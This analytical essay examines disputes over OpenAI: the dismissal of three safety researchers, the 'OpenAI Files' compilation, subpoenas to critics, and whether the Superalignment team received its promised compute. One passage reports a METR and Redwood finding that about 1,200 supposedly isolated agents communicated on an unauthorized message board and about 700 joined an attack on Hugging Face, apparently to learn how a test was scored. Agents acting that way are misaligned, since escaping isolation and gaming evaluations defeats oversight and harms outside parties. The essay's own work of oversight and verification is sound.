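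These statements are consistent with each other, but a reader can't check any of them. "Mishandled sensitive information" could describe either selling a model's code or forwarding a safety result to an approved evaluator through the wrong channel.

The researchers gave more detail in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer | Who or what could confirm it |
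|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | METR's staff and messages; the policy in force at the time |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company intellectual property; senior people supported the work | The directors and executives he dealt with; the material he sent |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting; she reported opening a sensitive email within minutes | The executive; her requests to the IT department; mailbox logs |

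OpenAI did not publicly confirm or deny that it had given these reasons. Korbak said he was told his reason verbally and that "nothing was put in writing". Balesni heard his on an exit call. OpenAI's written explanations are public statements and an internal memo, none of which describes a particular act by a particular person.

The third parties haven't settled the matter either. METR could say whether Korbak sent anything that surprised its staff, but it declined to comment to NPR. It depends on OpenAI for access and may have promised confidentiality. The executive in Wang's account would be an especially good witness, because a report "within minutes" would have a timestamp.

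### Reading both sides' denials

An unnamed research leader wrote in the internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." This contradicts Balesni, who wrote that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. It doesn't contradict Korbak's account of what OpenAI had told him, because a company could dismiss someone for being too open with METR, an evaluator, and still truthfully deny dismissing people for raising concerns.

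OpenAI was also unclear about whether the researchers' communication with METR had anything to do with the dismissals. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which seems to imply that the sharing was part of it. But according to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to that communication when it answered *Fortune*.

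The researchers' denials need the same care. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni flatly denied being the source of a leak to the technology news site The Information about models that would be harder to monitor. That denial is specific, and the reporter who received the leak would know if it was false. About their dealings with outsiders, they wrote only that at no point "do we believe" they had gone beyond their jobs. They also wrote that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the rules, which is weaker than saying he followed them.

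Balesni acknowledged sharing material with outsiders after removing the sensitive details. He and OpenAI may agree about what he sent but disagree about whether it was still sensitive or who had the authority to decide. He also denied sharing "company intellectual property", which is a narrower category than "sensitive information".

The dispute depends largely on which rules were in force at the time. OpenAI called its policies "clear", but Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Dated versions of those policies, and any approvals Korbak received, would show who was closer to the truth. OpenAI could publish the policies without revealing anything private about the researchers.

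OpenAI dismissed all three at once, which is odd because Wang's case has little to do with METR. The company may have wanted to remove three outspoken people and used whatever it could find against each. Or it may have looked into three close colleagues while investigating leaks and found a different violation by each. All three had posted on X in September in favour of slowing frontier development or about other safety concerns, which fits the first explanation. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on the subject, so support for a slowdown can't by itself explain why OpenAI chose these three. It would help to know how the company treated less outspoken employees who had broken the same rules.

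Both sides could also be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone else. In that case, proof of the violation would not establish OpenAI's motive.

### The phones and the letter from Congress

A further explanation appeared later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Constantin (2026) described this report in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, an article about 20 House Democrats writing to Altman on October 29. The researchers hadn't mentioned phones or Signal in their letter three weeks earlier, though they may not have known that OpenAI considered the messages important.

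Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would want them, but so would many people who work in security. Ilya Sutskever used a disappearing email to send his memo to OpenAI's own directors. If OpenAI required staff to keep their work messages, using disappearing ones might break a rule whatever they contained. Their deletion also removes the best evidence, which could have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI's case.

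The chats are harder to interpret because OpenAI had allowed researchers from METR and Redwood to examine its internal records on the Hugging Face attack. Messages to someone at Redwood might have been part of that investigation, or they might have bypassed the channel OpenAI had approved for it. Greenblatt could say which, and he is one of the few possible witnesses who don't work for OpenAI.

The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They set a November 13 deadline for answers to this and ten other sets of questions. Members of Congress writing on their own can't compel an answer, but they can make a refusal more noticeable and ask more exact questions than a company usually asks itself.

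In their letter, Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access. Later, in mid-November, OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would assess it from inside the company. This shows that OpenAI had not ended the relationship, but not whether METR has as much access as it would otherwise have had.

### Who can break a deadlock?

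When a company and its former employees contradict each other, someone else needs to see the records and be free to report what they contain. Courts can order a company to produce documents and make witnesses answer under oath. If the researchers sued over their dismissals, for example, their lawyers could ask for the policies, the investigation file and the executive's testimony, though a settlement could keep much of that secret.

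Regulators and lawmakers can protect evidence before anyone is ready to use it. The Next Web reported that fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the Hugging Face incident. Such a demand doesn't make the records public, but a company that deletes them after receiving it faces much more serious questions.

Informal requests are less effective, and a company can answer them accurately while leaving out the most important fact. On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent security lapses. Both replied, but Casar's office (2026) called OpenAI's response insufficient because the company hadn't released its logs. Publishing raw logs might expose passwords or unrepaired weaknesses, so OpenAI could have had a good reason to withhold some of them. In their October letter, the House Democrats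 cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's August 31 reply did not mention those warnings. It is harder to see a security reason for that omission.

A company can also hire its own reviewer, as OpenAI did when it asked WilmerHale to examine Altman's removal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 statement, the law firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

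WilmerHale concluded that the directors had the authority to fire Altman but didn't have to. That leaves open whether he misled them and whether they were right to fire him. The firm had better access than any journalist, but outsiders received only OpenAI's summary, so they can't see which incidents the firm examined, whom it believed, or whether it asked Jason Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. A written report, even with names removed, would have allowed people who were present to point out errors.

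METR and Redwood made much more of their work public, publishing a detailed report in August 2026 after examining OpenAI's internal records on the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. Outsiders could not have established these facts from Hugging Face's side alone.

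The reviewers called their review "brief". Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access", and that they couldn't rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Being chosen by OpenAI doesn't make the reviewers dishonest, and they published findings that embarrassed the company. But six days limits how many records they could read themselves, and supervision may discourage employees from speaking freely. A company that chooses what reviewers see can also mislead them without altering any documents.

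Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to longer arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI set out its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| Reviewer | Access | What the company controls in publication |
|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale, on Altman's removal | Interviews and more than 30,000 documents | OpenAI published a short summary of an oral briefing |
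| METR and Redwood, on the Hugging Face attack | Six days with internal records, under supervision | METR and Redwood published their own report |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Access within a scope agreed with each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

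A redaction is better than a veto because the rest of the report still appears. How much better depends on who decides what is confidential. OpenAI and its three former researchers disagree about this, and if confidentiality is defined broadly, the one date or message that would settle a dispute could be redacted. Readers could judge redactions more easily if each report marked them and stated whether the assessor had agreed to them. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, since a warning about a model is less useful once the company has released the model.

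The agreed scope also limits what an assessor can check. An assessor studying how well OpenAI monitors its models might learn whether the employees' warnings before the Hugging Face attack were justified, but might not see the file on why OpenAI dismissed Wang. To resolve the dispute over the dismissals, OpenAI would have to show the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings to a reviewer whom both the company and the researchers trusted, and let that reviewer publish a separate conclusion about each person.

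## What can a compilation such as the OpenAI Files establish?

People who can't send a reviewer into a company can still collect public claims and documents about it and arrange them by theme. Two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published one such compilation, *The OpenAI Files*, on June 18, 2025. They called it the most comprehensive collection to date of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture.

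According to The Verge's *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year. He spent the last month turning it into a website of more than 50 pages, drawing on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports. The site has four themes: OpenAI's planned restructuring, Sam Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. It pairs old company statements with newer ones, quotes former staff, and proposes reforms such as closer vetting of leaders. Its makers said they had received no money or other help from Elon Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. OpenAI declined to comment.

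According to The Tech Oversight Project's press release for the launch, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the compilation draws on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. But Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that news outlets had already reported much of the material. Several articles can rest on one person's account, so the number of sources doesn't show how many people had firsthand knowledge.

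Some coverage made the site seem closer to the events than it was. iAfrica attributed the report to former employees, although two watchdogs produced it. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* (2025) described it as a collection of internal documents, which could suggest a leak. However, Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that the source material did include confidential conversations with former employees. If those conversations only pointed Johnston towards public documents, readers can check the documents themselves, but they can't check any entry that depends on the conversations.

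### Ten entries and their root sources

The table sorts ten of the site's entries by root source, as of June 2025. The entries cover all four themes, but a different ten could give different proportions.

| Root source | Entries | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Company document | OpenAI planned to remove its cap on investors' profits; departing staff risked their shares if they didn't promise silence | The documents |
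| Legal filing | Filings named Altman as chairman of Y Combinator, a post he never held; he had a large stake in Reddit, an OpenAI partner | The filings, but not what Altman knew or intended |
| Named firsthand statement | Jan Leike's post that safety had "taken a backseat" | The post |
| Quotation reported by a journalist | Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever each doubted that Altman should lead the company to artificial general intelligence (AGI) | The article, but not the conversation |
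| Anonymous account | Altman misreported the lawyers' view of a safety review; senior staff at Loopt, his first company, twice asked its board to fire him; OpenAI cut the time for safety tests | Very little, until a witness went on the record or a document appeared |

Four of the ten entries start from a document, but a document rarely proves everything in the entry. *The OpenAI Files* quotes a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. The text proves that OpenAI made the threat, but not that the company carried it out.

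The journalist Dmitriy Filonov listed the main findings under each theme in a summary also titled *The OpenAI Files*. One is that Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to employees' shares, although he had signed documents that allowed it. His signature makes the denial harder to believe but doesn't disprove it, since executives sign many papers they haven't read closely.

The Y Combinator filings have a similar limit. Anyone can check whether they list Altman as chairman, but they don't show who wrote that line or whether that person knew it was wrong. The Reddit stake is easier to confirm, because a listed company has to disclose its largest shareholders. For Altman's holdings in private companies, such as Helion Energy, the site gives what The Verge called the nonprofits' "best guess".

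The front page shows quotations from Leike, Murati and Sutskever in the same format, under the heading "Voices from Inside OpenAI". Leike published his own words, but the other two quotations come from an *Atlantic* article by Karen Hao, so readers depend on Hao's sources for what Murati and Sutskever said and to whom. The site gives the outlet and date under each quotation, so readers who check can easily see this difference.

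### Entries that share a root

Murati is the source of two of the ten entries, her own quotation and the claim about the lawyers. She also supplied most of the screenshots Sutskever relied on in his case against Altman, which is the subject of Efrati's column *What Ilya Saw* (2025). Sutskever's opinion, though his own, is therefore not fully independent of hers.

Hao also reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to Nolan. The Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020, so their complaint has a different origin from Murati's. The front page also links to a *Washington Post* article from December 2023 in which unnamed senior employees called Altman psychologically abusive. Murati and Sutskever were both complaining about him that autumn and may be among those employees. Treating the *Post* article and the two *Atlantic* quotations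 as three sources could therefore count the same people twice.

Filonov's summary lists the exit agreement under two themes, as evidence about Altman's honesty and as evidence of secrecy. Both uses are fair, but they rest on the same agreement. The phrase "recklessness and secrecy" comes from a *New York Times* story of June 4, 2024, about a group of insiders. The front page of the OpenAI Files uses the phrase as a heading and links to the story, and Warren and Trahan cited the same story in their letter to Altman two months later. Because both took the phrase from one story, its repetition is circular reporting. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the 11 current and former OpenAI employees who signed an open letter that day had offered few details, so repeating the signers' complaint adds nothing that an investigator could test.

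In one entry, either Filonov or the site seems to have merged two events. Filonov cites the claim about the lawyers as an example of Altman lying to board members. But Altman allegedly made that statement to Murati, and his disputed statement to the directors was about the GPT-4 enhancements. A reader who relies only on the summary would look for the wrong witnesses.

Company replies are missing from several places where they would help. Leike's post appears without the answer OpenAI's leaders gave. Filonov's summary of the entry on shorter tests also contains no reply, although OpenAI had denied in 2024 that it cut corners on GPT-4o, according to Windows Central. On the profit cap, the site says OpenAI admitted that it was acting to satisfy investors. OpenAI had also given another reason, quoted in the forum thread *Can some business person give us a summary on PBCs*, that the cap had made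 sense when one company might dominate AGI but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". Readers need to see that reason to judge it, even if they may find it convenient.

### What a collection adds to its parts

A compilation is most useful when a company has changed or removed what it once said. Altman announced his move to chairman on Y Combinator's website, and the firm later deleted the announcement. Without a record of the original, a reader would see no connection between that page and the later filings.

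The comparisons of old and new statements are also hard to dismiss, because OpenAI made both statements. In March 2019 OpenAI said it had designed its new company to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation, which must "balance shareholder interests, stakeholder interests, and a public benefit interest". Moving from putting the mission first to balancing it against other interests is a real change, and it is visible without insider testimony. But the site labels the second statement "Now", although it was already six months old. OpenAI had since dropped its plan to make the business independent, saying in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The site mentions this reversal elsewhere and expresses doubt that it is genuine.

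Putting incidents side by side can also reveal a pattern that no single article shows. The Loopt story is useful because it concerns a different company in an earlier decade, so Loopt's employees could not have picked up their complaint from colleagues at OpenAI. However, anyone who described the complaint to a reporter after November 2023 would have known that OpenAI's board had fired Altman.

A pattern of complaints is weaker evidence when someone went looking for them. The Midas Project describes its work as countering "corporate propaganda" and raising awareness of corner cutting, so it has little reason to collect cases in which OpenAI delayed a launch to finish a test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year's search would find enough complaints to fill such a site for nine in ten badly run companies and six in ten well-run ones. The site's existence would then have a likelihood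 ratio of only 1.5, which would raise an even chance that OpenAI is badly run to 60 percent. The individual entries may be much stronger evidence. A better test of the overall pattern would be to spend a year searching for complaints about Anthropic or Google, using the same inclusion rules.

### "Draw their own conclusions"

Johnston told The Verge that the site was "an archival project" that asked readers to "draw their own conclusions". In the press release from the same day, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the research showed that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". Haworth also accused him of self-dealing and of refusing to spend money on making products safe.

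The two statements come from different people at different organisations, but the site itself is closer to Haworth's statement. Its front page calls the restructuring "the final unmasking" of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth. Readers can follow the links and disagree, as with any openly argued case, but they should not expect the site to be an archive that includes the evidence for the other side.

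Haworth's three accusations also differ in strength. Helen Toner's account of the GPT-4 approvals is good evidence that Altman told directors something untrue, though not that he knew it was untrue. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner also said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. This is evidence that he withheld something important, which is a serious failing in a chief executive but isn't the same as lying. For "self-dealing", Altman would need not only a stake in a partner company but also to have influenced the deal or hidden his interest from the people who decided on it. The third accusation is the weakest, because the evidence on testing and computing power suggests that OpenAI may have invested too little in safety, not that it refused to invest.

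OpenAI has published its own compilation, which, like the OpenAI Files, invites readers to examine the evidence while making accusations. In *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, OpenAI says it has collected the facts "for anyone who wants to examine them for themselves", then in the next sentence attributes Musk's behaviour to jealousy and regret. Readers should treat both collections the same way, by following the links to the documents and setting aside the compilers' characterisations.

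### How the entries have aged

A March 2026 copy of the Files' front page gives June 18, 2025, as the date of its last update. Such a label can be misleading, as the one on OpenAI's GPT-4o scorecard was, but here the text agrees with it because the page still describes the restructuring as a plan.

By then OpenAI had carried out the restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it after securing 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring closely. The most important, in its view, is that the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit now owns 26 percent of the business and Microsoft 27 percent.

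The site was right that OpenAI would replace the capped-profit structure. Its broader warning, that the mission would lose its legal priority, was only partly right, because the concession preserves that priority for safety decisions but not for the rest of the business. The concession's effect depends on enforcement. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* noted before the agreements that no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever faced liability for failing its public mission. *Fortune* treated the 74 percent of the company that the nonprofit doesn't own as control it had given up, but the power to appoint and remove directors can matter more than share ownership.

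The claim about the lawyers gained the most support, because Murati later confirmed it under oath. She did not confirm the stronger version, in which GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Her *Atlantic* quotation is now harder to interpret, because she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay.

*The New Yorker* repeated the Loopt claim in April 2026. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the article, mentions a senior employee who compared Loopt's blurring of ambition and achievement to Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. This comparison adds evidence only if the magazine interviewed the employee rather than taking it from earlier reporting. Even then, the employee would be a firsthand witness to Loopt's culture, but not necessarily to the appeals to the board.

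The entry on Y Combinator became more doubtful. According to Filonov's summary, the firm forced Altman out for being absent and pursuing personal gain. Paul Graham has since denied removing him, and Altman says nobody fired him. Gizmodo nevertheless wrote in 2026 that Altman led the firm "until he was removed". The same *New Yorker* article added some context to the Amodeis' complaint by quoting notes about one of their confrontations with Altman. Mowshowitz reproduced the passage in *OpenAI #16*, including Altman's reply that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

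Because the OpenAI Files stop in June 2025, they also lack the documents that came out in the Musk trial. The Verge (2026) began listing the exhibits when the court released the first of them on April 29, 2026, and added others as they appeared. One is a June 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that safety "should be a first-class requirement" for their planned laboratory. The email, which became public ten months after the site stopped, would have been a good starting point for a comparison with OpenAI's later conduct.

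Filonov lists a new investigation of Altman among the site's proposals, and that proposal looks stronger now. The WilmerHale review left no written report, and Techzine relayed a finding by *The New Yorker* that six people involved thought the inquiry seemed designed to limit transparency. People close to an inquiry can resent its outcome, so their opinion doesn't establish that this was the intention. The missing report is a better reason to want another investigation.

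### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

On August 19, 2025, a man came to Johnston's home with legal papers from OpenAI. Field reported that the papers were two 15-page subpoenas, one for Johnston and one for the Midas Project, a nonprofit where he was the only employee. They were part of OpenAI's defence against Musk's lawsuit and suggested that Musk might be behind the nonprofit.

OpenAI asked for the project's funding sources, with dates and amounts, and for its documents and messages about OpenAI's governance and structure. The Decoder reported that the demand also covered communications with journalists and lawmakers. Johnston said in an interview quoted by Futurism that OpenAI wanted to know "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them".

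OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff. In posts on X described by Fortune (2025), Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext and of trying to intimidate supporters of California's AI safety bill, SB 53, while legislators were still debating it. His subpoena asked for documents about the bill and its possible effect on OpenAI.

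| | The nonprofits | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who funds the critics? | The Midas Project denied any support from Musk or other competitors; Johnston put its income at under $75,000 the year before | Musk could be backing groups that oppose the restructuring |
| Why the subpoenas? | To intimidate critics and find out whom they talk to | To look for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors |
| Why Encode? | It had worked on SB 53 | It had filed a brief in the Musk case |
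| What about SB 53? | OpenAI fought the bill | OpenAI did not oppose it, and only offered comments |

Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave most of the company's answers. His suspicion that Musk was involved had some basis. *The New Yorker* later reported that Musk's intermediaries had circulated dossiers about Altman, and Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #15* that Encode's brief supported some of Musk's arguments. But sharing arguments with Musk isn't evidence of being funded by him. Johnston said that if Musk were funding the Midas Project, he would have to be "very thrifty about it", and neither Field nor The Decoder reported any evidence of such funding.

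The income figure is useful because it comes from a tax form that outsiders can check. It limits how much anyone could have given the Midas Project that year, though it doesn't identify the donors. It also doesn't cover the other publisher, the Tech Oversight Project, which had not reported receiving a subpoena by October. If OpenAI mainly wanted to know who had paid for the Files, it is odd to question only one of the two publishers.

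The breadth of the requests is the best evidence for the nonprofits' view. OpenAI could have tested its theory by asking about Musk's donations, without requesting every document on the restructuring or on SB 53. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so breadth alone doesn't prove an intention to intimidate. But in August a judge was already reconsidering how much evidence OpenAI could seek, after seeing the scope of what it was trying to obtain. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking up. He had an interest in staying quiet, so his criticism carries more weight than a rival's would.

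Proof that Musk had funded the OpenAI Files would have mattered more for some entries than for others. The wording of OpenAI's 2019 statement would be the same whoever had paid to republish it. Readers would have more reason to worry about what the compilers had left out and about any entry that relied on a private conversation.

Whatever OpenAI intended, its subpoenas made this kind of work more expensive and riskier for sources. As of October, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI asked for, but he couldn't get insurance against future legal costs, and at least one insurer cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Any former employee who had spoken to him in confidence now had to consider that OpenAI might find out from his files. A compiler who uses only public documents has no confidential sources to expose.

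### Asking every company the same questions

Scorecards partly avoid a compilation's selection problem by applying the same questions to every company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI developers partly on their survey answers. The institute isn't neutral either, since it campaigns on AI risk, and OpenAI subpoenaed both it and its president in 2025.

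In its July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who controls the publication of outside safety tests. OpenAI answered that evaluators could publish freely if they tested a model after its release. Results from testing before release were under a nondisclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system cards. This is unusual insider evidence because the company gave it officially and it isn't flattering. Readers of a system card can learn from it, without relying on an anonymous tester, that an outside tester's most worrying result might be missing.

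In a form sent to a different developer, the Future of Life Institute asked whether the company had a written policy of notifying authorities if a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. The company could choose between no policy, notifying regulators, and notifying both regulators and the public, or describe some other arrangement. Fixed choices make it harder to reply with a general assurance and make answers easy to compare. A company that has such a policy can also publish it as proof, but only people inside the company would know whether anyone followed it when a model exceeded the threshold.

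Other scorecards leave out insider claims. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores disclosure, gives a developer a point for naming its web crawler (the program that collects text from websites) and explaining how to block it. What former employees say about the developer doesn't affect that point. Wang and colleagues similarly ignored leaks and press reports when they scored the White House commitments. This approach protects companies from false accusations but misses true ones that only an insider could make.

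A survey could make more use of insiders' accounts, without grading them directly, by asking companies about the facts that insiders dispute. The institute could ask every developer how many days its testers had with the final version of each model, without any insider having to go on the record. If OpenAI had answered "three weeks" for GPT-4o, the people who described one week of testing to *The Washington Post* would have had a specific statement to contradict, and a reporter would have known which record to ask for.

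## How is one claim taken from allegation to verdict?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it disbanded the Superalignment team, which led that research, and insiders said the team had never received anything close to that much computing power. OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. Nobody has published a record of what the team received, so outsiders have to base a verdict on the wording of the promise, insiders' accounts, and the company's answers.

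### What did OpenAI promise?

This section tests the claim that OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the computing power it promised in July 2023. The claim has two parts: what OpenAI promised and what it delivered. The promise is public, so it is the place to start.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI announced the new team and dedicated the 20 percent "to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the same 20 percent "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. Someone who read only the opening would probably conclude that the computing power was going to the team, and immediately, but the later paragraph supports neither conclusion.

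Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, explained the promise in two interviews that summer. He told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI could already use or had on order. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that the new team might have more computing power per person than almost anyone. Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". Another team might use much of the 20 percent to scale up a method his researchers had developed. Leike became a critic of OpenAI the following year, so his explanation, which helps the company's case, deserves a lot of weight.

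The 20 percent was also a fixed amount, based on OpenAI's computing power in July 2023. If that computing power grew tenfold, the promise would cover only 2 percent of the new total. Retellings soon omitted this limit. Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources, and The Next Web later described a pledge of 20 percent of the company's compute.

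OpenAI never published a schedule for providing the computing power it promised. One person familiar with the team's work said the team didn't get one either, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024). The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent in each. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth, which would be 14 to 17 percent if the yearly shares had to add up to 20.

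| Reading of the promise | What OpenAI had to provide by May 2024 | Support in the 2023 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent for the team from the start | 20 percent of the July 2023 compute, continuously | The opening paragraph, read alone |
| 5 percent a year for the team | 5 percent of it, continuously | "Over the next four years", if spread evenly |
| 20 percent for superintelligence alignment, in any team, by July 2027 | No fixed amount | The later paragraph, and Leike's explanation of it |
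| 20 percent for safety work of every kind, by July 2027 | No fixed amount | Very little |

OpenAI has used the last reading since 2024. It fits the announcement badly, because OpenAI wrote there that the team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

### Who says what, and how do they know?

| Date | Statement | Root source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
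| Summer 2023 | The compute is for the problem, not necessarily the team | Leike | Firsthand, as the team's joint head |
| May 17, 2024 | The team was sometimes "struggling for compute" | Leike | Firsthand |
| May 21, 2024 | The team never had anything close to 20 percent, and leaders refused its requests for more | About six unnamed people | Familiar with the team's work; unclear who saw the budget |
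| 2024 | OpenAI "just didn't keep the commitment" | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Firsthand for the team, until his dismissal |
| July 31, 2024 | The promise covers safety work across the company, and OpenAI is upholding it | Jason Kwon, for OpenAI | Could ask for the records; unclear whether he did |
| August 1, 2024 | The same, with "at least 20%" | Sam Altman | Could know firsthand |
| April 2026 | The team got about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware | Sources of *The New Yorker* | Unclear |

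Kahn's article in *Fortune* contains the most detail. OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter, and researchers could request extra, known as "flex" compute, between allocations. Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team received far less than 20 percent in the regular budget and that leaders routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

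The team had about 25 members, and any of them could have known firsthand that leaders had refused a request. Far fewer would have known how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, including chips it had ordered but not received. All six sources may therefore have learned from one person, perhaps a team leader who saw the budget, that the team's share fell short of 20 percent. Their reliance on one person would matter less if the gap was very large, since a researcher could tell 2 percent from 20 without knowing the exact total.

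The sources disagreed on one point. Five said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which cost the team Sutskever's influence. The sixth said the problem had existed from the beginning. Both could be true, but people repeating an agreed story would probably have told it the same way, so the disagreement is a small reason to think the sources hadn't agreed on one.

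Aschenbrenner is the only former member to say under his own name that OpenAI broke this promise. OpenAI listed him as a contributor to the 2023 announcement, so he was well placed to know what it meant. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the company made the commitment because something more urgent than long-term safety research would always come up, and that this then happened. He also said that OpenAI had used the promise to recruit people. The announcement supports this, because its appeal for "excellent ML researchers and engineers" comes straight after the 20 percent commitment.

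OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner, which gives him a motive to criticise it. But he had also turned down almost $1 million in equity rather than sign a nondisclosure agreement, so he was freer to speak than most former colleagues. A more basic limit on his verdict is that he left within the first year of a four-year promise, so "didn't keep" can only describe that year.

In 2026, *The New Yorker* reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. It is unclear from Tech Brew's summary what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of all OpenAI's computing power at the time, and that total had doubled since July 2023, then 2 percent of it would equal 4 percent of the July 2023 total on which the promise was based. However, the age of the chips would reduce the team's effective share, because older chips do less work per hour.

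Other reports add little corroboration. Quartz retold Kahn's story, so it relies on the same sources. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* relayed a TechCrunch report that the compute never materialised. TechCrunch may have had its own source, but the team was so small that this person could easily have spoken to Kahn too.

### How OpenAI answered

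Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike's resignation posts in May 2024. They wrote about testing and the need to keep raising the level of safety work. Kahn and Axios both quoted from the reply, but neither quoted anything in it about the 20 percent.

The first direct answer came after five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on July 22. They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If not, they asked for the actual percentage.

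The senators' question was easy to evade. They replaced superintelligence alignment with the much broader "AI safety" and left out "secured to date". They also asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving one by answering yes. Kwon answered yes, as NDTV reported, and described a multi-year allocation. He wrote that OpenAI had meant the compute from the start for "safety efforts happening across our company" and not for a single team.

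Kwon was half right. The 2023 announcement and Leike's interviews support what he said about the team, but not what he said about safety efforts in general, because OpenAI had promised the compute to one research problem and described its other safety work as separate. Altman went further the next day. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model*, he wrote "as we said last july" and then described a commitment to safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI had not said that the previous July. He also left out that the promise covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, which makes it sound larger than it was.

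### Three explanations and one matrix

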